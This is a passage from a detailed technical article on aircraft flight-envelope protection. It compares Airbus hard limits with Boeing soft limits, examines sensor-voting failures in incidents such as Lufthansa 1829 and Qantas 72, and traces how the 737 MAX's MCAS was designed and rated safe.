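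In the Airbus procedure, the pilot pulls the stick fully back and applies full thrust. In the Boeing procedure, the pilot also applies maximum thrust, but rolls level, raises the nose to about 20 degrees, retracts the speed brakes by hand, and then adjusts pitch to stay at the edge of the stall warning. A marker on the 777's display shows the pitch limit.

Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage in the committee's open-loop tests, in which the pilot makes a set input and doesn't correct it. In closed-loop tests, in which the pilot adjusts the controls to reach a target, pilots reached the target sooner and more consistently in the A330. The full-back-stick pull also worked better than the 3-degree-per-second technique on the A330, added no risk of exceeding limits, and required no special training. On the 777, an aggressive pull to 17.5 degrees generally worked better than the gentler technique.

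The 777 could reach higher pitch rates and more g. This shortened the time it spent below the height where the manoeuvre began, but didn't necessarily reduce the height it lost.

Supporters of hard limits value them mainly for their consistency. The accident report on American Airlines Flight 965, which Rogers cites, shows how much consistency can matter. The conventional aircraft hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. Investigators found that perfect tracking of the stall-warning angle could have put it 300 feet above its initial point of impact.

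Supporters of soft limits can point to the open-loop result. If hard limits don't save height, a design can leave the last part of the aircraft's performance available to the pilot with little loss. The ALPA team preferred the 777 design because it keeps that performance available in emergencies the designers might not have foreseen. Rogers calls this a subjective judgement.

The consistency result seems more important for terrain escape. The manoeuvre can begin anywhere between approach speed and a 300-knot descent. At the slow end, the wing stalls before it can produce 2.5 g, so a 777 pilot has no extra g to use. ALPA has an institutional interest in pilot authority, which makes its favourable findings on the Airbus more credible. But the two aircraft differ in wing, weight and thrust as well as in their limits, and pilots on a planned test flight know what is coming. Surprise would probably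 widen the gap in consistency, although these flights couldn't measure that.

The committee also found that no US airline flying Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft used the full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. If an airline has taught its crews not to trust a hard limit, the limit can't help them pull up aggressively.

### Proposals to combine the two

Rogers's preferred design is a hard limit with an override. If pulling the stick fully back wasn't enough, the pilot could press a button on the stick to raise the limit. In the version Aviation Today describes, one press would raise it from 2.5 to 3 g, and another would raise it to 3.5 g.

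Other systems already work like this. On the MD-90 airliner, a pilot can push the throttles past a physical stop for emergency thrust. Its engines, normally rated at 25,000 or 28,000 pounds, can then produce over 30,000. On the Embraer EMB-145, one button on the control yoke disables the autopilot, the elevator trim and the stick pusher, a device that pushes the column forward near a stall.

Lauber objected that an extra half g could stall an aircraft that was already close to stalling. This would be true if the button released the angle-of-attack limit, but a designer could release only the load-factor limit and keep stall protection. He also objected that pilots would need training to use the button and that there were no data on which to base a procedure, which is harder to answer. Few airline pilots experience anything near 2.5 g, even in training, and a pilot seconds from hitting a mountain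 would have to decide that the normal maximum wasn't enough.

Pilots' organisations have continued to press for overrides. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, holds that pilots must be able to override or disengage automated systems instantly and retain ultimate authority over the aircraft. Boeing's soft limits meet the demand for instant override more easily than Airbus's hard limits, because pilots override them with the same movement they are already making.

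### Experiments with stick forces

Modern motorised sidesticks can produce resistance like a 777 column's, so researchers can add soft feedback to an aircraft with hard limits. In *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016) combined this feedback with limits that change in flight. Ice on a wing lowers its stall angle, so a fixed alpha max can be too high. Their system recalculated the limits from estimates of the aircraft's current condition and signalled them through the stick. They report that it significantly supported airline crews in simulated approaches and landings, but this result is for the changing limits and stick forces together.

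Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues tested stick forces alone in *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (2019). Eleven professional pilots flew an A320 model in a moving-base simulator at Delft University of Technology. They averaged about 9,400 flight hours, 4,100 of them on Airbus aircraft. When the aircraft left its safe region, the stick gave a 10-newton tap lasting a tenth of a second. It then became stiffer as the aircraft approached the actual limit, and vibrated at low speed. Its neutral position also moved to show the pilot a correction that was needed or that the computers were already making.

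Each pilot flew three situations with and without the stick forces: windshear in normal law, windshear in alternate law, and icing in alternate law. Alternate law in the experiment had no angle-of-attack limit, so the forces acted as a soft stall limit there. The forces didn't significantly improve height loss or flight-path error, margins from the limits, or workload. The pilots still clearly preferred having them, and the forces didn't hinder them.

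The experiment had 11 pilots, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Professional pilots also tend to stay away from limits, so protection has little to improve.

*Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) summarises two later designs that gave clearer results. One used uneven vibrations to show pilots which way to move the stick. It didn't improve performance at first, but pilots learned the task faster. The other pushed the stick away from the limit and made flying safer from the first use. When the researchers turned that force off, the pilots' performance immediately got worse.

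This dependence weakens a common argument for soft limits, that they keep pilots practiced at flying near the edge of the envelope. Pilots can come to rely on a guiding force, as the Perpignan crew relied on automatic trim. The Delft researchers recommend vibrations for training and guiding forces for operations. This combination may reduce the problem, but they propose studying it further.

### Hard and soft protection in cars

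The Delft experiments added forces to an aircraft but didn't compare blocking the pilot with resisting the pilot. Studies of driver assistance have made that comparison. In a driving simulator, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) tested three ways of preventing a lane change into a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. One system sounded a warning, a soft system made the steering wheel heavier, and a hard system cancelled the driver's steering. The hard system prevented collisions better than the other two, and the soft system did about as well as the warning.

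The first result is largely expected, because cancelling the driver's steering should prevent a collision almost regardless of what the driver does, as long as there really is a car in the blind spot and the system has detected it. It is more surprising that steering resistance added so little to the effect of a warning sound. This suggests that designers can't count on a heavier control to stop a determined operator. The finding doesn't transfer directly to the 777, because airline pilots train with their controls and the forces and time scales differ.

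In *Sharing of control for avoiding collisions*, Muslim and Itoh compared resisting the driver's steering with cancelling it. Drivers reacted earlier and made fewer errors when the wheel resisted them. A driver who feels the wheel stiffen can work out what the system has detected, but cancelled steering may just feel like a broken car. Preventing the immediate collision and helping the driver understand it may therefore call for different designs.

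All of this assumes the system is right. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (roughly, "Can machines prevent human-error accidents?"), argues that hard protection is effective if the machine's judgement is guaranteed never to be wrong. In his example, a loaded petrol tanker brakes suddenly just ahead of a driver, who can't avoid a collision even by braking fully. Swerving toward a car approaching from behind may then be the least bad choice, but a hard system would prevent it. ALPA's argument about a pilot facing a mountain has the same structure. Even with accurate sensors and a correctly set limit, the designer may have left out the most important danger.

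### What the accident statistics can show

Airbus stated in 2023 that loss-of-control accidents had fallen by 89 percent for the latest generations of airliners with flight-envelope protection. Its article doesn't give a baseline, the number of accidents or the number of flights. If the figure compares accidents per flight with the previous generation, the newer airliners had about one accident where the older aircraft would have had nine, a reduction large enough to take seriously.

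Stall accidents point the same way. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths and no fly-by-wire aircraft involved. If fly-by-wire aircraft made up a share p of flights and had the same risk as the rest, the chance of that result would be

(1 − p)²⁷

This is about 6 percent if the share was one tenth and 0.2 percent if it was one fifth, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless the share was small.

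But besides envelope protection, newer aircraft have better displays, more reliable systems and more complete warnings than older ones. Old aircraft often pass to operators with less money for training and maintenance. Upset training and safety oversight have changed over the same decades. Even comparing old and new aircraft in the same year removes only some of these effects.

The figure also can't show that hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus's examples of protected aircraft include the Boeing 777 and 787, whose soft limits pilots can override. The examples also include Embraer's E-Jets, whose fly-by-wire system Niedermeier and Lambregts describe as much simpler.

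A fair test would compare Airbus and Boeing fly-by-wire aircraft, but there are too few accidents. By 2012, according to Niedermeier and Lambregts, manufacturers had delivered 6,318 Airbus fly-by-wire airliners and 1,011 Boeing ones. Two of the Airbus aircraft had crashed after stalling: the A320 at Perpignan and an Air France A330 over the Atlantic in 2009. At the same rate per aircraft delivered, the expected number of such accidents in the Boeing fleet would be about 0.3. The chance of seeing none would be over 70 percent, so Boeing's lack of such accidents by then is almost no evidence about which design is safer.

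The magazine African Pilot (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2024, loss of control overtook crashes in which pilots flew a controllable aircraft into terrain as the main contributor to airline accident deaths worldwide. This is consistent with Airbus's claim, because the share of deaths from loss of control can grow when other kinds of accident become rarer, and the total includes aircraft without envelope protection.

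The percentages don't show that the crews in the fly-by-wire stall accidents had no working hard limit to prevent the stall. Sensor faults had kept stall protection from working properly at Perpignan and over the Atlantic. Van Baelen and colleagues describe another case, AirAsia Flight 8501, in which an A320 had dropped into a degraded protection mode before its prolonged stall.

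## What a hard limit does with false sensor data

A sensor fault can also have the opposite effect from the one in those accidents, triggering a working stall limit when the wing is far from a stall. The control law then lowers the nose as designed, even while the pilot is pulling back.

### How three sensors vote

Airbus fly-by-wire airliners carry three angle-of-attack vanes so that the flight computers can identify a faulty one. Each vane feeds its own air data unit, which converts the local reading into an angle of attack for the whole aircraft. On the A320 family, the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) calculate the mean of the three values and reject any unit whose value differs too much from the mean. This account comes from Airbus, as reported by Germany's accident investigators in an interim report, BFU (2015).

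As long as units 1 and 2 pass the check, the computers use only those two for further calculations, including stall protection, and the third vane, unit 3, only helps to expose a faulty unit.

The table shows two examples of the check, with an illustrative rejection threshold of 1.5 degrees. In the first row, vane 3 is faulty. In the second, vanes 1 and 2 have frozen and vane 3 is correct.

| Case | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Vane 3 | Mean | Distances from the mean | Rejected |
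|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty vane | 2.0° | 2.2° | 6.0° | 3.4° | 1.4°, 1.2°, 2.6° | Unit 3, correctly |
| Two frozen vanes | 4.2° | 4.6° | 1.4° | 3.4° | 0.8°, 1.2°, 2.0° | Unit 3, wrongly |

The check finds the reading that disagrees with the others, and it has no way of telling whether that reading is the false one.

Designers accept this because two sensors should rarely fail together. If each vane fails on one flight in 100,000 and failures are independent, two of the three fail on the same flight about 3 times in 10 billion flights. But if 1 percent of failures have a cause that also disables a second vane, such as water that freezes in both, the rate rises a thousandfold, to about 3 in 10 million. The two failed vanes must also give similar readings to pass the check, which is likely if they freeze within a minute of each other in a steady climb.

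### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack vanes stuck on a Lufthansa A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board. The aircraft took off in rain, and about eight minutes later, in air at −35°C, the reading from vane 1 stopped changing at 4.2 degrees. The reading from vane 2 stopped at 4.6 degrees a minute later. Both readings were probably close to correct at the time, so nothing looked wrong.

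The stall-protection thresholds, however, kept changing. Alpha prot, the angle at which the protection takes effect, falls as Mach number rises, and the aircraft was climbing and accelerating. The captain saw the band that marks the protection rising unusually fast on the speed scale. The co-pilot reduced the climb from about 800 to 500 feet per minute to gain speed. That was a sensible reaction to an apparent shortage of speed, but a higher Mach number brought alpha prot closer to the frozen reading.

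The autopilot disengages itself only when the measured angle of attack is a full degree above alpha prot, so it kept flying after alpha prot had dropped below the false reading. The co-pilot then disengaged it to lower the nose slightly. The aircraft was then at Mach 0.675, where alpha prot was 4.2 degrees and alpha max was 5.8. According to Airbus, the computers were using an angle of 4.5 degrees. The protection activated immediately and pushed the nose down.

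The co-pilot pulled the stick back to three quarters of its full travel over 15 seconds. The nose still dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, he said that the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the nose came up. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet after losing some 4,000 feet, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

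With working vanes, this control loop corrects itself. The nose drops, the measured angle falls to the commanded angle, and the nose-down command ends. A frozen vane doesn't register the drop, so the command continues. The only way to end it with the stick is to raise the commanded angle to the frozen value. Under the simplified stick relation used earlier for alpha protection, without its damping term, this takes a stick position of

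s = (α_frozen − α_prot) / (α_max − α_prot)

where 1 is fully back. The next table applies this to a frozen value of 4.5 degrees. Only the thresholds at Mach 0.675 are from the flight. The others are illustrative and assume that alpha prot and alpha max stay 1.6 degrees apart as they fall.

| Flight condition | Alpha prot | Alpha max | Back stick needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than Mach 0.675 | 4.8° | 6.4° | None, protection inactive |
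| Mach 0.675, autopilot off | 4.2° | 5.8° | 19% |
| Faster | 3.4° | 5.0° | 69% |
| Faster again | 2.9° | 4.5° | 100% |
| Beyond that | 2.6° | 4.2° | 119%, which is impossible |

The third row is close to what happened next. The aircraft settled at Mach 0.79, and the captain had to hold the stick about two thirds of the way back to stay level. The relation is approximate because it leaves out delays and damping, but it explains why the co-pilot pulled more and more to little effect, since the pull he needed was growing too.

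The last row is the dangerous one. A nose-down command makes the aircraft accelerate, which lowers the thresholds further and strengthens the command. If alpha max falls below the frozen reading, no stick position can stop the nose-down movement. *Navigation* (2015), a directive on the vanes from the European aviation regulator, EASA, also warns that in the worst case full back stick can't stop this movement and the crew could lose control.

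The computers rejected air data unit 3, the accurate one, 62 seconds after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The dive was already well under way by then, and the protection had been using only vanes 1 and 2, so the rejection didn't cause the dive. Most likely the dive caused the rejection, because the true angle of attack fell while the frozen values stayed the same.

With the same false reading, a 777 would probably have made the control column heavy to move but left the crew full use of the elevator. Their ability to stop the descent would not have depended on the Mach number.

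### How the crew got out of it

The crew checked pitch and power settings against the handbook and concluded that the indicated airspeed was right. The handbook had no procedure for the situation. They reset both flight augmentation computers, which changed nothing. They had to keep pulling back on the stick, the autopilots wouldn't engage, and the protection had blocked any further nose-up trim.

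The aircraft had automatically sent all three angle-of-attack values to Lufthansa's technicians seven minutes after the upset, and the crew exchanged text messages with them. The aircraft's fault display pointed to the third angle-of-attack channel, so the technicians first suggested switching off air data unit 3 if necessary. The crew did this at 08:36. It had no effect because the ELACs had already rejected that unit, and the crew switched it back on.

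At 08:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen at too high an angle. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew did so at 08:59. The system had already rejected unit 3, so with unit 2 off it dropped into alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack limit. Fifty-five minutes after the upset began, the captain no longer had to pull, and the automatic trim and autopilot worked again.

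The manufacturer of the vanes later examined all three and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. A ground inspection may therefore not reveal a vane that freezes in flight.

On 9 December 2014, five weeks after the flight, EASA ordered operators of the A320 family to add an emergency procedure to the flight manual and inform their crews before the next flight. Airbus's procedure is to switch off two of the three air data units. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014) extended the order to the A330 and A340, which have the same systems.

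In May 2015 EASA ordered operators to replace the captain's and first officer's vanes, if they were of certain older types, with a type designed to cope better with heavy rain. Operators had seven months for the A318 and A321 and 22 months for the A319 and A320. The third vane could still be of the type Lufthansa had used. Mixing types should make it less likely that all three fail in the same conditions, though EASA doesn't give this as a reason.

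### Qantas 72

The computers can also receive false values from one of the three vanes even when the vanes themselves agree. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three combined air data and inertial units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The other two units worked normally throughout. About two minutes after the spikes began, the nose dropped abruptly.

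According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, the nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet. In a second, milder pitch-down less than three minutes later, it lost another 400 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

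The A330's computers normally averaged angle-of-attack values 1 and 2 and used the third for comparison. If value 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the other two, the computers used an earlier good value for 1.2 seconds. This was a reasonable way to ignore a momentary glitch, but the computers could accept a second spike as genuine if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the holding period ended.

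In an illustrative case, the true angle of attack is 2 degrees and each spike reads 50. The first spike makes the computers hold 2 degrees. If a second spike is present when the hold ends, the average becomes (50 + 2)/2, or 26 degrees. That is far above the stall angle, so the protection responds to a stall that isn't happening.

The spikes occurred because the unit's processor occasionally mislabelled data, sending the value of some other measurement as an angle of attack. The unit's self-tests flagged its inertial data as invalid, but it still sent the air data on as valid. The ATSB found only three cases of this failure in over 128 million hours of operation by units of that model, and the other two caused no upset. The spikes could move the elevator only if they came at a particular interval.

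A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known flight on which the flaw had caused a pitch-down, a rate of about 3.6 events per 100 million hours. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" and judged the rate acceptable for that category. The aircraft therefore met its certification standard for such a failure, although the pitch-down injured 119 people. Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992, and its peer reviews, safety assessment, simulations and tests did not find the flaw.

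Airbus then rewrote the algorithm. The new version still averages values 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold, according to a separate notice on the safety issue (ATSB, 2011). It adds more checks of the three values against each other and monitors each value for oscillation. If it finds a problem, it rejects the unit for the rest of the flight. Qantas had the interim version on all its A330s by November 2009.

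Permanently rejecting a unit is the right response to intermittent spikes, because a unit that has failed once may fail again. It is less suitable when the vote has rejected a good unit. The Lufthansa A321 used different computers, but its system made this kind of mistake when it discarded the only good vane. A designer can make the rejection rule quicker and stricter to catch a single bad unit, but the system will then discard good units more often when the other two are wrong together.

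### JetBlue 1230

The most recent large case began inside a flight control computer and doesn't seem to have involved a false activation of stall protection. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These facts come from the NTSB's text as reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an entry in an independent database of the board's records.

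The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. In a fault report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue traced the movement to ELAC 2, one of the two elevator and aileron computers. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators at BEA, adds that the upset probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. Comparing three vanes does not protect against this fault, because it arises after the computers have compared them.

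Airbus concluded that one ELAC model running software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the structure. On 28 November 2025, EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives. EASA's directive required operators to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short positioning flights without passengers. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 still needed the work.

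Many people doubted the solar explanation. Visual Approach, an aviation analyst's newsletter, found no intense radiation in the solar data for that day or the days before it. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar data centre, also reports no burst of solar protons at the time and describes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system as more likely. Either kind of particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, so the disagreement is about where the particle came from.

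Visual Approach also points out that a real solar storm in mid-November produced no reported ELAC failures, but this could have happened even if Airbus was entirely right about radiation. Suppose ordinary background radiation causes one such upset a year across the whole fleet. Six hours at ten times the normal radiation would then add the equivalent of 54 hours of normal exposure, and the expected number of extra upsets would be 54/8,760, or about 0.006.

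Passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, dispute the radiation explanation. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they point to the switch between ELACs and allege that JetBlue already knew of problems with these computers. But both explanations could be true, because a flipped bit could have caused the switch or left a bad value that mattered only during it.

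SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except radiation. This method can't identify a cause that Airbus didn't test. The remedy, replacing L104 with the earlier standard L103+, is more informative because it suggests that L104 handled some disturbance worse than its predecessor had, whether or not that disturbance was radiation. The NTSB's text is consistent with this, since it lists the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor without mentioning radiation.

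The NTSB published a preliminary report in January 2026, and its investigation was still open in August. By then it had brought in an adviser from Northrop Grumman LITEF, a German maker of navigation sensors, so the inquiry may extend beyond the ELACs.

### A B-2 and an F-35A

Military aircraft often depend on their flight computers more than airliners do, because many are hard or impossible to fly without artificial stability. The US Air Force has lost two very expensive aircraft after their computers received false data while the aircraft were near the ground.

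A B-2 bomber crashed while taking off from Guam on 23 February 2008. The B-2 measures air pressure with 24 sensors in its skin, and humidity had left moisture in three of them. The comparison between sensors worked at first. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*, the three gave different readings from the other 21, and the system indicated that a recalibration was needed.

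The recalibration removed the disagreement and created the fault. If moisture adds an error m to a sensor's reading, calibration subtracts m to bring the sensor back into line. The crew then switched on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required, and the moisture evaporated. The correction remained, so each of the three sensors now read

true value + 0 − m

and was wrong by the same amount in the other direction. No error message appeared during taxiing. O’Connor and Lloyd (2009), in *The Unknown Known*, a NASA safety briefing based on the Air Force's accident investigation, report that a yellow air-data caution came on during the take-off run and went out after several seconds. The crew saw more than 100 knots on the display, their threshold for continuing, and went on. They were 12 knots slower than the display indicated.

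Just after lift-off, the computers calculated a negative angle of attack and raised the nose to 30 degrees. The bomber was heavy, slow and a few feet off the ground. It stalled, its left wing hit the runway, and both pilots ejected. The general who led the investigation told Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, that the pilots "didn't make any mistakes" and that the aircraft had performed as designed.

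Some maintainers had known since 2006 that running the heaters before calibration dried the sensors, but nobody had written this into the procedure. O'Connor and Lloyd say this was partly because people on the flight line thought the calibration was a harmless adjustment to the altimeter and didn't realise that the same data was used to steer the aircraft. To understand the system, the board had to find design engineers who had left the programme more than ten years earlier. The Air Force now requires the heaters to be on before anyone calibrates the sensors.

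On 28 January 2025, an F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. Water in its hydraulic fluid froze and made the landing gear malfunction, according to the Air Force investigation described in The Aviationist's *Hydraulic Fluid Contamination and Ice Buildup Led to January F-35A Crash* (2025). The aircraft then received a false signal that it was on the ground, and its computers switched to the control mode for ground operation while it was still flying. The pilot could no longer control it and ejected.

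Here the false data selected the wrong control law, rather than triggering a limit or corrupting a measured angle. Aircraft commonly detect that they are on the ground by checking whether their weight has compressed the landing gear struts. Ice that stops one strut from extending can also stop another, so adding more sensors of the same kind would help little. A cross-check against an unrelated measurement, such as airspeed or height above the ground, would make this error less likely, although each added condition can also keep the aircraft from changing modes when it should.

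### Taking the false data away

The Lufthansa pilots were right to pull back, and the B-2 pilots were right to try to lower the nose. Neither crew could fix the problem with the stick, because the computers evaluated every input against false data about the aircraft. The remedy was to cut off that data or switch the computers to a mode that didn't use it.

Airbus's procedures after Qantas 72 had the same purpose. Within eight days of the accident, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off both the air data and the inertial part of a unit showing the relevant fault. It had to revise this procedure twice by early January 2009, once to cover switches whose "off" lights failed to come on and once after a second Qantas flight had the same unit failure. The final version also required crews to turn the unit's selector to off so that no other system would use its data.

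Such a procedure can prevent a repeat but not a first pitch-down that is over in two seconds. The pilots of JetBlue 1230 also could not have switched anything off in time, and the autopilot recovered the aircraft. The B-2 crew had only seconds and very little height. The Lufthansa crew had 27,000 feet of altitude, fuel for hours and technicians on the ground who could read the vane values, but still took most of an hour to find the right switch.

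The emergency procedure that followed is quicker because it requires no diagnosis. The crew can switch off any two air data units, and in alternate law a frozen vane on the third no longer matters. But they lose protection against a real stall for the rest of the flight. The Lufthansa pilots spent the last hour before Munich getting used to how the aircraft handled in alternate law and preparing to land.

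## How MCAS was designed and judged safe

On the Lufthansa flight, two of the three vanes had to freeze together before the stall protection acted on false data. MCAS read only one of the 737 MAX's two vanes on any flight, so one false reading could activate it. Boeing accepted this because it expected pilots to notice a false activation and correct it within seconds.

### Larger engines and a lighter column

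Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because of the aircraft's engines. In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more efficient Airbus A320 and chose to modify the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The 737 is a 1960s design that sits low, and the previous generation's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. To fit larger engines on the MAX, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward.

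At high angles of attack, the new engines and their casings pushed the nose up, so the pilot needed less force on the column to raise it further. Test pilots noticed the column getting lighter as they pulled back in the wind-up turn, a certification manoeuvre in which the pilot tightens a turn at high speed. US rules require more resistance than this, because a column that goes light near the stall makes it easy to pull too far.

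Boeing considered adding vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software that moves the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot is pulling back on the control column. The pilot needs more elevator to hold the same angle of attack, and so has to pull harder.

MCAS makes the column heavier by deliberately putting the aircraft slightly out of trim. Unlike the 777's soft protection, this uses up some of the elevator's travel.

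### Was it an anti-stall system?

The FAA says the purpose of MCAS is to adjust how the control column feels to the pilot. After the accidents, the FAA and Boeing tested the aircraft extensively and found that its basic stall characteristics comply with the rules with or without MCAS. The FAA also says the aircraft would not meet its requirements without MCAS. Both statements can be true if, without MCAS, the aircraft would fail the requirements for column forces but not those for stall characteristics.

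*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that Boeing first adopted MCAS for high-speed handling. Boeing then extended it to low speed because the stall characteristics were unacceptable with the older speed trim system alone. The review panel included the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. When an aircraft stalls in a certification test, the nose is supposed to drop by itself. The panel thought that in Boeing's tests with flaps and landing gear up, the drop probably came from MCAS moving the stabilizer. It could not rule out that MCAS and related functions amounted to a stall protection system.

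FAA guidance does not accept a stall-identification system that a single failure can falsely trigger. If Boeing and the FAA had treated MCAS as a stall-identification system, it probably could not have relied on one angle-of-attack vane.

MCAS was not an anti-stall system in the Airbus sense, because it set no limit on the angle of attack. Some critics overstate the airframe's problems, including Greg Travis, a software engineer quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who calls the airframe "dynamically unstable". During the international review, Boeing flew wind-up turns to about 2 g with the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, inoperative, and found nothing unsafe. But the original certification tests without the system had stopped at 1.6 g in turns and, in stalls, one second after the stall warning. The FAA's reassurance about full stalls therefore seems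 to rest mainly on later tests. "Not an anti-stall system" fairly describes the first design but only partly fits the version that Boeing delivered.

### The delivered logic

MCAS worked as follows on the aircraft that Boeing originally delivered.

1. The flaps are fully up and the autopilot is off.
2. The angle of attack from one vane exceeds a threshold that depends on Mach number. MCAS alternates between the left and right vanes from flight to flight.
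3. The stabilizer moves nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The total movement is smaller at high Mach numbers and reaches 2.5 degrees at low ones, which takes about 9 seconds.
4. When the angle of attack falls below the threshold, MCAS moves the stabilizer back.
5. If the pilot uses the electric trim switches, the movement stops or reverses. Releasing the switches resets MCAS, and if the measured angle is still high five seconds later, it starts a new nose-down movement.

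When a vane is stuck at a high value, MCAS never reverses its command, and each new command moves the stabilizer a further fixed amount from its current position. A pilot who never touched the electric trim would therefore get one nose-down movement, but using the trim even for an instant would lead to another. Pilots normally retrim when the column becomes heavy, and here doing so also rearmed MCAS, which had made it heavy.

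The pilot's trim was slower than MCAS, too. With the flaps up, the switches move the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, so a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to undo a movement of 2.5 degrees. If the pilot trims back for t seconds after each full command, the mistrim after n commands is

i = n × (2.5 − 0.2t)

| Pilot trims back for | After 1 command | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 seconds | 0° | 0° | 0° |
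| 8 seconds | 0.9° | 1.8° | 2.7° |
| 4 seconds | 1.7° | 3.4° | 5.1° |
| 1 second | 2.3° | 4.6° | 6.9° |

These figures assume low Mach numbers and a pilot who waits for each movement to finish. A pilot who intervenes earlier has less movement to reverse, but still has to reverse all of it each time.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS started out as a much smaller function. The values below come mainly from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

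| | Original design | Delivered design |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | High speed | High and low speed |
| What triggers it | High angle of attack and high load factor | High angle of attack |
| Largest single movement | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Boeing's programme leaders approved the change on 30 March 2016, a year before certification, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near low-speed stalls. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so MCAS needed more movement to produce the same effect. The effect of a given movement grows with the square of airspeed, so 2.5 degrees at one speed matches 0.6 degrees at about twice that speed.

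The fourfold increase looks modest by that measure only if the aircraft stays slow, and lowering the nose tends to make it accelerate. If MCAS moves the stabilizer at 200 knots and the aircraft then accelerates to 300, the same movement has 2.25 times the effect.

Removing the load-factor condition may have mattered as much as the larger movement. A bad vane doesn't alter the measured load factor, so under the original conditions it could not have triggered MCAS by itself in straight flight. Extending MCAS to low speed meant dropping the condition, because a slow approach to a stall happens at about 1 g, where the condition would have prevented MCAS from acting. This removed a safeguard, although Boeing had probably not intended the condition as one.

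Boeing reassessed the hazard after the change. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots evaluated the new version in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard classification stayed the same.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing assumed a pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction, which may help explain this. In 4 seconds at 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer moves about 1.1 degrees, which the pilot should be able to overcome. The 2.5-degree limit hardly matters in that case, but if the pilot takes 10 seconds, MCAS can move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. At the same rate, the original version would have stopped by itself after about 2 seconds, however slow the pilot was. The redesign therefore made the outcome depend on how quickly the pilot responded.

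In flight testing on 13 June 2016, a Boeing test pilot found that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that pilots could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. This may have been true of electrical faults the aircraft could detect, but a bent or miscalibrated vane can send a wrong value that the air data unit still marks as valid.

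At a meeting on 22 June, the team decided to raise the activation threshold, which solved the test pilot's problem. The team also discussed false readings, judged MCAS minor compared with the other systems that would react to them, and saw no need for a redesign. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. That is true only if the pilot fully reverses each movement, as in the first row of the mistrim table.

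### The "major" rating and its assumptions

Aircraft safety assessments rate a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how reliable the system has to be. A major failure may reduce control or add to the crew's workload, but the crew should be able to cope. Boeing rated an uncommanded MCAS movement, up to the system's full authority, as "major" in the normal flight envelope, and this rating did not require MCAS to use a second angle-of-attack vane.

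The NTSB lists four assumptions about pilots behind the assessment:

- They will readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it won't take exceptional skill or strength.
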